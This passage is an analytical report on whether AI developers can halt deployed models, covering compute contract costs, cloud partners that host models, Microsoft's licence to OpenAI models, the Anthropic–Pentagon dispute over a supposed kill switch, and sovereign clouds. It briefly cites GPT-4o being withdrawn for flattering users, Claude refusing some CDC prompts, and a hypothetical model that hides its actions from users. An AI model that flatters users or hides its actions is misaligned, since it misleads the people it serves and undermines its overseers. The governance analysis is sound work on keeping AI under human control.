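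In November Musk said SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back, according to Infobae. That should make a long pause cheaper for Anthropic, which might be able to negotiate an early exit. But SpaceX trains its own Grok models at one of the same sites, so it could use the returned capacity for them. A safety committee could accept that if it was worried about a flaw in Claude, but not if it was worried about the pace of AI development in general, because the pause would help a competitor go faster.

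### Revenue that partners collect

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude through their own cloud services. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. That is about $7.8 billion of the $16.29 billion total for the half-year.

If Anthropic turned off only the service it sells directly, nearly half of its business would keep running. To stop the rest, it would need either technical access to the models its partners host or the partners' cooperation. It would also need the partners' help to tell customers what had happened, since a company that buys Claude through Amazon may never have dealt with Anthropic's sales staff.

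A cloud partner that had to refund its customers would probably want to deduct the money from what it owed Anthropic. Anthropic's income from that partner could then stop at once, before anyone had agreed who should bear the loss.

The partners might not resist a halt strongly. Each would lose its fees, which accounted for $2.7 billion of the growth in Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026. But each also sells its own models, and Anthropic warns investors that they could favour those. A partner could easily move customers to its own model during a halt and then have little reason to send them back.

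OpenAI has gained more partners of this kind. Under its April 2026 agreement with Microsoft, it can sell all its products through any cloud company. Amazon had already become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft, but more companies may have to act before a model is off sale everywhere.

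### November 2023

After dismissing Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board found out how much a cloud partner could do. The nonprofit's directors, who then controlled the whole company, said Altman had not been consistently candid with them. They told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing, but had no board seat.

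Three days later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. By 22 November OpenAI had announced that Altman would return as chief executive with a mostly new board.

That same week Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that customers would not need to worry even if OpenAI disappeared. He said Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work, and added, "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

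Nadella's claim about rights is fairly credible, because Microsoft had a licence and was already running OpenAI's models on its own machines. His claim about people is weaker. Microsoft had many capable researchers, but those who had built GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, still worked for OpenAI. Nadella was also trying to calm customers and shareholders, and Microsoft never had to show that it could develop the next model alone.

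OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make the dismissal last a week. They had not ordered anyone to stop a model, so the episode didn't test a halt. If they had ordered one that week, Nadella's account implies that Microsoft could have kept selling GPT-4 while OpenAI's staff prepared to leave.

### Microsoft's licence since 2025

At the time of the dismissal, OpenAI said that Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. In principle, the board could have kept OpenAI's most powerful models from Microsoft, but only by declaring them AGI.

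The two companies changed this in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. In a joint announcement, they extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032 and included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use, until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

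OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new computing contracts before other suppliers.

On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. According to OpenAI's summary (2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same technology to others. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share through 2030. Those payments are capped and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", which Foley takes to mean that the AGI clause has gone.

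The new payments affect what each company would lose if OpenAI stopped selling a model. Microsoft would probably receive less from OpenAI's revenue share. But if Microsoft kept selling the model under its licence, it could keep all the revenue, and OpenAI would receive no share that it could threaten to give up.

### Whether a halt by OpenAI binds Microsoft

The published terms do not clearly require Microsoft to stop using a licensed model because OpenAI has halted it. The April summary gives an end date for the licence but does not mention suspension or withdrawal. The safety committee's powers do not create such a requirement, because they concern OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", and Microsoft is not one.

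The phrase in the October announcement that most helps OpenAI's case is "appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI could argue that a guardrail is meaningless if Microsoft may keep running a model that OpenAI considers too dangerous for anyone to use. Microsoft could reply that the phrase applies only to models developed after AGI, and that it means filters and monitoring, which Microsoft can provide itself. The April summary does not repeat the phrase, but that does not prove the companies dropped it, since a short announcement leaves out most of a contract. The full agreement may well have a suspension clause.

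OpenAI is in a stronger position before Microsoft has the model. The committee can order OpenAI to halt "the release of models or AI systems", and it could reasonably treat delivery to Microsoft as a release. Microsoft might claim that OpenAI had broken the licence, and the October terms on internal models would give Microsoft an argument even if the public had never used the model. But a claim for damages would not immediately give Microsoft the model weights.

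The companies have also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times he had heard that Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first disputed this, then confirmed that it had run a test before the board's review. The test was small, and the board later approved it. This is the closest known case to the question of whether a developer can halt a cloud partner's work abroad.

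Microsoft would probably stop using a model if OpenAI showed it alarming test results, because Microsoft would be liable to its own customers for any harm. Microsoft might well disagree if the evidence were ambiguous, and the published terms do not give OpenAI's committee the final decision.

### OpenAI's commitments at home and in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI has not published a filing like Anthropic's, so its cancellation terms are harder to assess. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) lists a five-year, $300 billion agreement with Oracle, a deal with the chipmaker AMD for six gigawatts of computing and one with Nvidia for ten. Gigawatts here measure the electricity the machines need. In February 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy two more gigawatts of capacity running on Amazon's own chips.

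Some of these promises are firmer than others. OpenAI's $300 billion promise to Oracle averages $5 billion a month, so three idle months would waste $15 billion if OpenAI had to pay evenly and could not cancel. The Nvidia deal began as a letter of intent, which usually leaves the main terms for a later contract. AMD agreed to let OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages that depend partly on how many chips OpenAI installs. A long halt could therefore lose OpenAI some of those shares, on top of any payments for idle machines.

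The suppliers depend on these payments too. According to Foley, Microsoft had $625 billion of unfulfilled cloud orders in early 2026, and 45% of that, about $281 billion, came from OpenAI. Microsoft could probably afford to wait for some payments during a halt, but it would have to explain to its shareholders why a large part of its future revenue had become uncertain.

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, its best-known data-centre project abroad, in May 2025. Under the plan, the Emirati company G42 builds a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

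As an operator, OpenAI should be able to stop its own training runs and services there. It would find it harder to decide what happens to the machines afterwards, because G42 built the site and Oracle helps run it. Either company might want to offer the idle capacity to other customers, which would reduce OpenAI's costs if the contracts let it share the income. The contracts are not public, so it is unknown how much rent OpenAI would owe during a halt or whether G42 could claim compensation.

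### What three idle months would cost Anthropic

Based on Anthropic's figures, leaving the SpaceXAI machines idle for three months would cost roughly $9.3 billion, at $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic could pay this with about 7% of the $131.7 billion it held in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026.

SpaceXAI is only one of Anthropic's suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the company's five computing deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year after delivery, or about $25.8 billion a quarter. Lost sales are a separate cost, and thezvi notes that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

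| Over three months | Amount | Share of the June cash and investments |
|---|---|---|
| Fees for SpaceXAI machines after full delivery | $9.3bn | 7% |
| Fees under the five largest deals after full delivery | $25.8bn | 20% |
| All revenue, at the third-quarter rate | $16.8bn | 13% |

Adding these rows together would be wrong because the second very likely includes the first. Anthropic would have to pay both bills even without a halt. If it paused training and left the machines idle, it would waste the fees, but its bank balance would be about the same as if it had kept training. If it stopped all service to customers, it would also lose up to $16.8 billion in revenue, plus refunds, minus the fees it no longer paid to the partners that sell Claude.

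The fees matter more to how long Anthropic could survive a complete halt. With no revenue, the $131.7 billion from June would cover the five largest deals for a little over 15 months after full delivery, before salaries and refunds. At the rate Anthropic was spending on computing in the second quarter of 2026, $5.6 billion a quarter, the same money would have lasted almost six years, so a halt becomes much more expensive as the machines arrive. The November listing and the share sales alongside it have since brought in about $105 billion more.

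### Whether fixed payments deter a pause

These payments may deter a pause. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's computing costs are largely fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. Executives who have promised hundreds of billions of dollars need revenue to keep growing, so they may demand stronger evidence of danger before they stop a model that earns it.

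The developer owes the same amount whether it pauses or continues, so a director choosing between the two should ignore that bill. Anthropic can also use the machines for other work during a pause. It runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says customers want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware.

Anthropic's finances support this reply for a pause in training. In the first half of 2026 it spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use, or about $3 billion a quarter. It spent another $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion in revenue, nearly $7 for each dollar spent serving them. At that rate, if a three-month pause freed all $3 billion of computing and customers wanted only a tenth of it, revenue would rise by about $2 billion. The real gain would probably be smaller, because new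 customers might pay less and some of the chips might not suit the work well. But a short pause in training could plausibly raise revenue for a while.

The reply is much weaker if the danger is in the model that customers are using. Anthropic could offer an older model instead, which some customers would accept, but others would move to OpenAI or Google. It could use the spare machines for safety research, which might shorten the halt but would bring in no money. Some of the machines would be difficult to rent to other companies. An analyst quoted in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* says TPUs are harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies can use them.

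A fall in revenue could also make it more expensive for Anthropic to borrow. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments. If it misses certain revenue conditions, UA.News reports, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13%, which would add about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Whether Anthropic incurs these costs depends on how the halt affects sales.

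The fixed payments are a poor reason to refuse a pause of a few weeks, particularly one that only stops training, but a much stronger reason to refuse a year-long halt. By then most of the new machines would have arrived, customers would have found other suppliers, and Anthropic might need to raise money from investors and lenders on worse terms. thezvi also reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to build better ones, and a long pause in training would stop that work.

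A developer could make a long halt cheaper by negotiating for it in advance. It might ask suppliers for the right to postpone deliveries during a safety halt, or to resell unused capacity and keep the income. Suppliers would presumably charge for this, since they borrow money to build data centres and their lenders want guaranteed revenue. SpaceXAI did agree to a 90-day exit, but it wanted the same right for itself.

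## What system design and court testimony show about switching off a deployed model

A developer that decides to halt a model, and can afford to, must still stop every running copy. Each copy needs the weights, chips to load them onto, and software that passes users' requests to the model and returns its answers. Someone can stop a copy by blocking the requests, shutting down the software or cutting the power. Deleting the weights makes the model harder to restart, unless someone has kept a backup.

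Who can switch off a deployed model depends on where the copy runs. A developer may run the model as its own service or let a cloud partner host a copy. Other copies run on isolated government or company networks, or on the machines of a national operator such as a licensed telecoms company.

### The developer's own service

When a business buys Claude directly from Anthropic, its software sends each request over the internet to Anthropic's systems, which check the customer's account and pass the request to a machine that has the model loaded. The weights stay on machines that Anthropic rents, so the customer never gets a copy. Anthropic's engineers administer those machines and install new versions of the model.

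An engineer can end the service by configuring the system to refuse requests for that model, without the customer's agreement or help. This could take minutes, though a developer that wants to move its customers to another model will probably go more slowly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Restoring the earlier version took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

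### Copies in a cloud partner's service

Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to models from several developers. According to Amazon's documentation, a developer delivers a model to Amazon, which copies it into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and runs. Each developer's models have a separate account in every region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). Developers can't access these accounts, so they can't see customers' prompts or the model's answers.

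Anthropic cannot log in to Amazon's Bedrock service and take Claude down. It would have to ask Amazon, whose engineers would need to disable the model in every region. Some customers also adapt a model with their own data, which creates a private copy that Amazon would have to disable too. Anthropic can only refuse to deliver the next version on its own.

Amazon could probably withdraw an Anthropic model within hours if it wanted to. But unless its contract with Anthropic allows a faster withdrawal, Amazon could keep to its normal schedule, under which a model stays available for at least 12 months after launch and customers get at least six months' notice before it is removed.

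A partner that sells a model does not always host it. When Microsoft started offering Claude in its Foundry service in November 2025, the models still ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, while Microsoft handled access and billing. Anthropic could stop such a service itself. The share of its sales that it could halt without help therefore depends on how each partner hosts Claude, and it can change when a hosting arrangement does. (OpenAI may lack both the access and the clear right to stop the copies that Microsoft holds under its licence.)

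### Copies on isolated networks

Google sells a version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, to customers who want a model on a network with no internet connection. It runs on machines in the customer's building and never needs to contact Google. Google began offering its Gemini models on it in 2025. The system's operators can work for Google, a local partner or the customer. To install an update, they download the files outside the network, check them and transfer them in.

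Gemini's weights are on the customer's premises, but the customer may not be able to read them. Google uses a feature of Nvidia's chips called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chip processes it. This protects the customer's prompts from outsiders and makes it harder for the customer to copy Gemini to other machines, but it doesn't stop Gemini from running on the machines it came with.

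If Google wanted to halt this copy, the operators would have to shut it down by hand. Google could order its own employees to do so, but they would be working in a secure building that belongs to the customer, quite possibly an army or an intelligence agency. If the operators worked for someone else, Google could only stop sending updates or ask them to shut the copy down.

### Copies run by a national operator

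A national operator decides who may use the model and whether to install a new version, and the developer has no technical way to shut the model down.

The developer may also have no legal way to switch off a deployed model. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, for anyone to download. The Apache 2.0 licence they came with grants an irrevocable right to use and copy them. The French telecoms group Orange was among the first companies to run them on its own infrastructure. If OpenAI later found a serious danger in gpt-oss, it could warn Orange but could not withdraw Orange's permission to use the models.

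A private licence can be much stricter. For example, Tarn could have reserved a right to suspend the model and required the telecoms operator to confirm any shutdown.

| Where the copy runs | Who holds the weights | Who controls access | Who installs updates | What must happen for it to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer, on rented machines | Developer | Developer | Developer's engineers block requests |
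| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon, using versions the developer delivers | Amazon's engineers disable it in every region |
| Isolated network | Customer or its cloud provider | Customer | The network's operators, with the customer's approval | The operators shut it down on site |
| National operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator's engineers shut it down |

A developer could design a copy of its model that it can stop remotely. For example, it could encrypt the weights so that the machines need a new key every month, which someone could carry into an isolated network as a file. If headquarters withheld the next key, the model would stop working when the old one expired. This works only if the operator can't extract the decrypted weights, which a government that held the machines might be able to do. Many customers would also refuse to depend on a model that a foreign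 company, or even a domestic one, could turn off. In 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having this kind of power.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the fullest public account of the dispute.

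Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means to enforce these contract terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that AI can assemble scattered public records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and that surveillance law had not caught up. He also said that current models were too unreliable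 to operate weapons without human control, although fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical for defence.

The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, thought a supplier should have no say in the matter. He met Amodei on 24 February and said other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

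The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The formal notice followed on 4 March under two laws, so the case went to two courts. The Pentagon also cancelled the $200 million agreement.

The government's withdrawal from Claude gives some idea of how long it takes to stop using a model. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages federal employment, blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself and its contractors 180 days. Claude was part of systems it used for intelligence analysis and operational planning, so a sudden stop could have disrupted them.

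Officials who called Claude a national-security risk still planned to use it for up to six months. If Anthropic had asked them to switch off the same copies that evening because of a worrying safety test, they might well have raised the same objection.

### Whether Anthropic had a "kill switch"

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, made the case for the designation in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a sworn declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the Pentagon's use of Claude or shut it off.

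Michael relied partly on two conversations. In one, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop it. In the other conversation, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions.

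Two Anthropic executives answered in sworn declarations on 20 March, quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its government business, wrote that Anthropic had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". According to the declarations, Anthropic staff could not log in to a Pentagon system to change or disable a running model, and the company could supply an update only if both the government and the cloud provider, Amazon, approved it.

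Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, wrote that the company had offered to state in the contract that it had no veto. The text it proposed on 4 March stated that the licence gave Anthropic no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

In a later declaration for the California case, Ramasamy said Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model after handing it over. According to Ramasamy, a deployed model doesn't change on its own. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before they replace the old one. Ramasamy also said Claude Gov includes software that gives prompts a risk score, but that Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't interfere with the model. In an April brief to the appeals court in Washington, Anthropic's lawyers also said the company had no visibility into deployed models, according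 to Axios' *Anthropic*.

Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which badly needed the court to believe him. But the Pentagon, which runs these systems, did not contradict him, though it could have done so with access logs or testimony from its own engineers. In his next declaration, dated 24 March, Michael dropped the claim about a remote shut-off and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that Anthropic's real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the lack of access as undisputed. Together, these facts are very good evidence that a developer can be unable to stop a copy of its own model.

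The evidence covers only the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude in 2025 and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A developer's influence can therefore differ between two government customers even when their models have almost the same name.

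According to AI News, the Pentagon told the court in March that it was working with cloud providers to ensure that Anthropic's leaders could not make unilateral changes to Claude.

### How the courts ruled

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law concerned an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system. She held that it applied to covert acts, not to a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms.

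Lin also doubted that the Pentagon feared sabotage. Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin pointed out that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update.

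The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, had to apply a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with interference in how the military obtained AI during a conflict (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

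At the hearing on 19 May, the judges asked whether Claude's "black box" nature justified the designation and whether the Pentagon could have ended the relationship by milder means. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", while Judge Neomi Rao seemed to agree with the government that courts should not second-guess the military's judgement of a security risk, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

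The government's argument about updates is stronger than its original one about a kill switch. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and each new version could have restrictions the Pentagon doesn't want. The Pentagon could keep an old version it had already tested, but that version would soon fall behind its enemies' models. Testing a new version would probably reveal a refusal that occurs often, but could easily miss one that appears only in rare circumstances, which might include a real operation.

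The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the 2018 law covers a risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered Anthropic's kill-switch point by saying the Pentagon could not use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Henderson dissented, arguing that the law required deceptive or subversive conduct and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions honestly and openly.

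Supporters of the Pentagon had made a similar argument after the California ruling. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The concern is fair, since a commander can hardly rely on a tool that might refuse a task, but it is mainly a reason to buy a different tool, which the Pentagon was always free to do.

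Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

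### What the missing switch means for safety

Anthropic's lack of access was its best defence against the charge of sabotage. It also means Anthropic's headquarters cannot stop these copies if it discovers the model is dangerous. Suppose a new test showed that Claude Gov sometimes hid its actions from its users. Anthropic could tell the Pentagon, withhold later models and ask it to stop using this one. The Pentagon would decide whether to stop, and its operators would have to carry out the decision. Since Anthropic can't see the prompts, it would have to rely on the Pentagon to confirm that they had done so.

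Anthropic had good reasons to accept this arrangement. An intelligence agency would not let a supplier read its prompts, and a remote switch would be an obvious target for a foreign hacker. The Pentagon also knows better than Anthropic what would happen if the model stopped mid-operation. But Anthropic knows more about how the model was trained and what its tests found, so the people with the switch may not understand the danger.

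The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives developers another reason not to build an off switch. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* argues that the government could now designate a software company because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and so "deny" the government access, and that the power to send updates could count too. The court did not decide such a case and might limit its ruling if one arose. But giving the Pentagon a model with an expiring key would fit the law's wording better than anything Anthropic did.

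A contract might solve part of the problem. The developer could promise to report serious test results within hours, and the customer could promise to practise a shutdown, name the people who can order one and confirm when it is complete. These terms would speed up a shutdown once the customer agreed to it, but they would not help if the customer, such as an army in the middle of a war, thought the developer was overreacting, which it might well do.

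### Sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud limits the power of a foreign parent company or government over a cloud service. Customers buy one because they worry that a foreign authority might read their data or cut off their service. The main designs differ in who owns the operator, who employs the staff and whether the service can continue if the foreign supplier disappears.

Chinese rules prevent foreign companies from running a public cloud in China directly, so Microsoft has licensed its Azure technology to 21Vianet, a Chinese data-centre group, since 2014. A 21Vianet company in Shanghai signs the contracts with customers and runs the service on machines that are physically separate from the rest of Azure. Microsoft's engineers need 21Vianet's permission to work on those machines.

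Amazon has kept ownership of the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 in Brandenburg, Germany. Amazon's German subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the European Union. Amazon says that the cloud can operate indefinitely without a connection to the rest of the world, and that staff in Europe would have a copy of the source code they need to maintain it.

In France, European companies control two operators of American cloud technology. The defence group Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's technology, and Google has only a minority stake. Orange and the consultancy Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. Both services are designed to qualify for SecNumCloud, a French security certificate that caps any one non-European shareholder's stake at 24%. S3NS obtained the certificate in December 2025. Its staff inspect Google's updates before installing them.

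Germany has a similar service for its public sector. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, runs Microsoft's technology in German data centres. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a plan to offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies through Delos from 2026.

| Service | Who owns the operator | Who employs the staff | Can it run cut off? |
|---|---|---|---|
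| Azure in China | 21Vianet | 21Vianet | Yes, but it needs Microsoft for new software |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon | Amazon's German companies | Indefinitely, according to Amazon |
| S3NS | Thales, with a minority interest for Google | S3NS | For a time, without Google's updates |
| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini | Bleu | For a time, without Microsoft's updates |
| Delos Cloud | SAP | Delos and its German contractors | For a time, without Microsoft's updates |

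Halting a model could be complicated in OpenAI for Germany, where OpenAI supplies the model, Microsoft supplies the cloud software and SAP's subsidiary Delos operates the service. The companies did not say in their announcement who could withdraw a model at short notice. If OpenAI kept direct technical access, the service would be less sovereign than German officials probably expect. Without that access, OpenAI's safety committee would need Delos to carry out a halt.

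Microsoft went further in April 2025, when its president, Brad Smith, promised to contest any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, in court if necessary. He also said Microsoft would store a backup copy of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use it if they had to take over. The promise protects only customers in Europe, and that July Microsoft cut off the Indian refiner Nayara Energy because of European sanctions. Even in Europe, Microsoft might have to comply with an order while contesting it, or after losing the case.

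The promise concerns government orders, so it would not prevent Microsoft from stopping a dangerous model on its own initiative. But partners who can keep a cloud running after an American order could also keep a model running after its developer tries to halt it, if they have the weights.

### Whether American ownership still gives US authorities a hold

Critics say that a sovereign cloud with an American owner is not really sovereign. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires American providers to hand over data within their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US without France's consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never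 happened. Legal scholars in Cologne advised the German interior ministry that American authorities can also reach data held by American companies' European subsidiaries.

The providers reply that they challenge unlawful requests and that such disclosures are extremely rare. Amazon says that since it began publishing these figures in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. It also says that the design of its machines prevents its staff from reading customers' data. This is a better answer than the record of past requests, because a company can't hand over data it has no way to read. This protection is somewhat harder to apply to AI, because a model has to process each prompt in readable form, so it depends on the chips and software around the model.

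A separate risk is that the US government could order Amazon to stop supporting its European cloud. Amazon, as the owner, could instruct the German companies to comply, and their managers might then face conflicting duties under American and European law. Amazon says the service doesn't depend on the United States and that its European staff could keep it running, but nobody has tested this against a real order.

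American authorities have less power over Bleu, S3NS and Delos because they could not order an American owner to shut them down, but they could still forbid Microsoft or Google to send updates. Vincent Strubel, who heads France's cybersecurity agency, acknowledged in early 2026 that clouds built on American technology are more exposed to such a cut-off, but thought no European provider was free of foreign technology. Without security fixes, a cloud becomes riskier to use as new flaws are discovered. The model it hosts could keep answering prompts long after that, because a deployed model doesn't degrade on its own, as Ramasamy testified about Claude.

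The features that worry these critics would often help a developer that needed to halt a model. If Tarn's model were running in Amazon's European cloud, Tarn could ask Amazon to halt it, and Amazon could instruct its subsidiaries to do so. At Bleu, which is owned by Orange and Capgemini, Tarn would have to persuade a company whose customers had chosen it because no American company could turn it off.

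## What happened when subsidiaries refused orders from headquarters

There is no well-documented public case of an AI developer's foreign subsidiary refusing an order to stop a model. The closest evidence comes from disputes at two chip companies: Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and electronics, and Arm China, which licenses chip designs to Chinese companies. In both disputes, the people running a Chinese company ignored orders for more than a year from others who had a strong legal claim to give them, though nobody was trying to halt a dangerous product.

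### Who owned Nexperia

Nexperia is a chipmaker with about 12,500 employees and headquarters in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands. Its factories in Hamburg and Manchester produce wafers, thin discs of silicon that each carry many chips. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut up the wafers, package the chips and test them. Before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

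Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, owns Nexperia, whose headquarters is in Nijmegen in the Netherlands. It bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for 33.8 billion yuan ($4.9 billion), according to Caixin Global's *Nexperia Disables China Staff Accounts as Control Dispute Escalates* (2026). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. The Nijmegen company owns the Chinese unit that runs the Dongguan plant. When that unit refused orders from Nijmegen, it had the backing of the headquarters' own shareholder, Wingtech, support that few subsidiaries could expect.

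### The Dutch intervention and the Chinese unit's refusal

On 29 September 2025 the US government extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by a firm on its trade blacklist. Wingtech had been on that list since December 2024, so the restrictions now applied to its subsidiary Nexperia.

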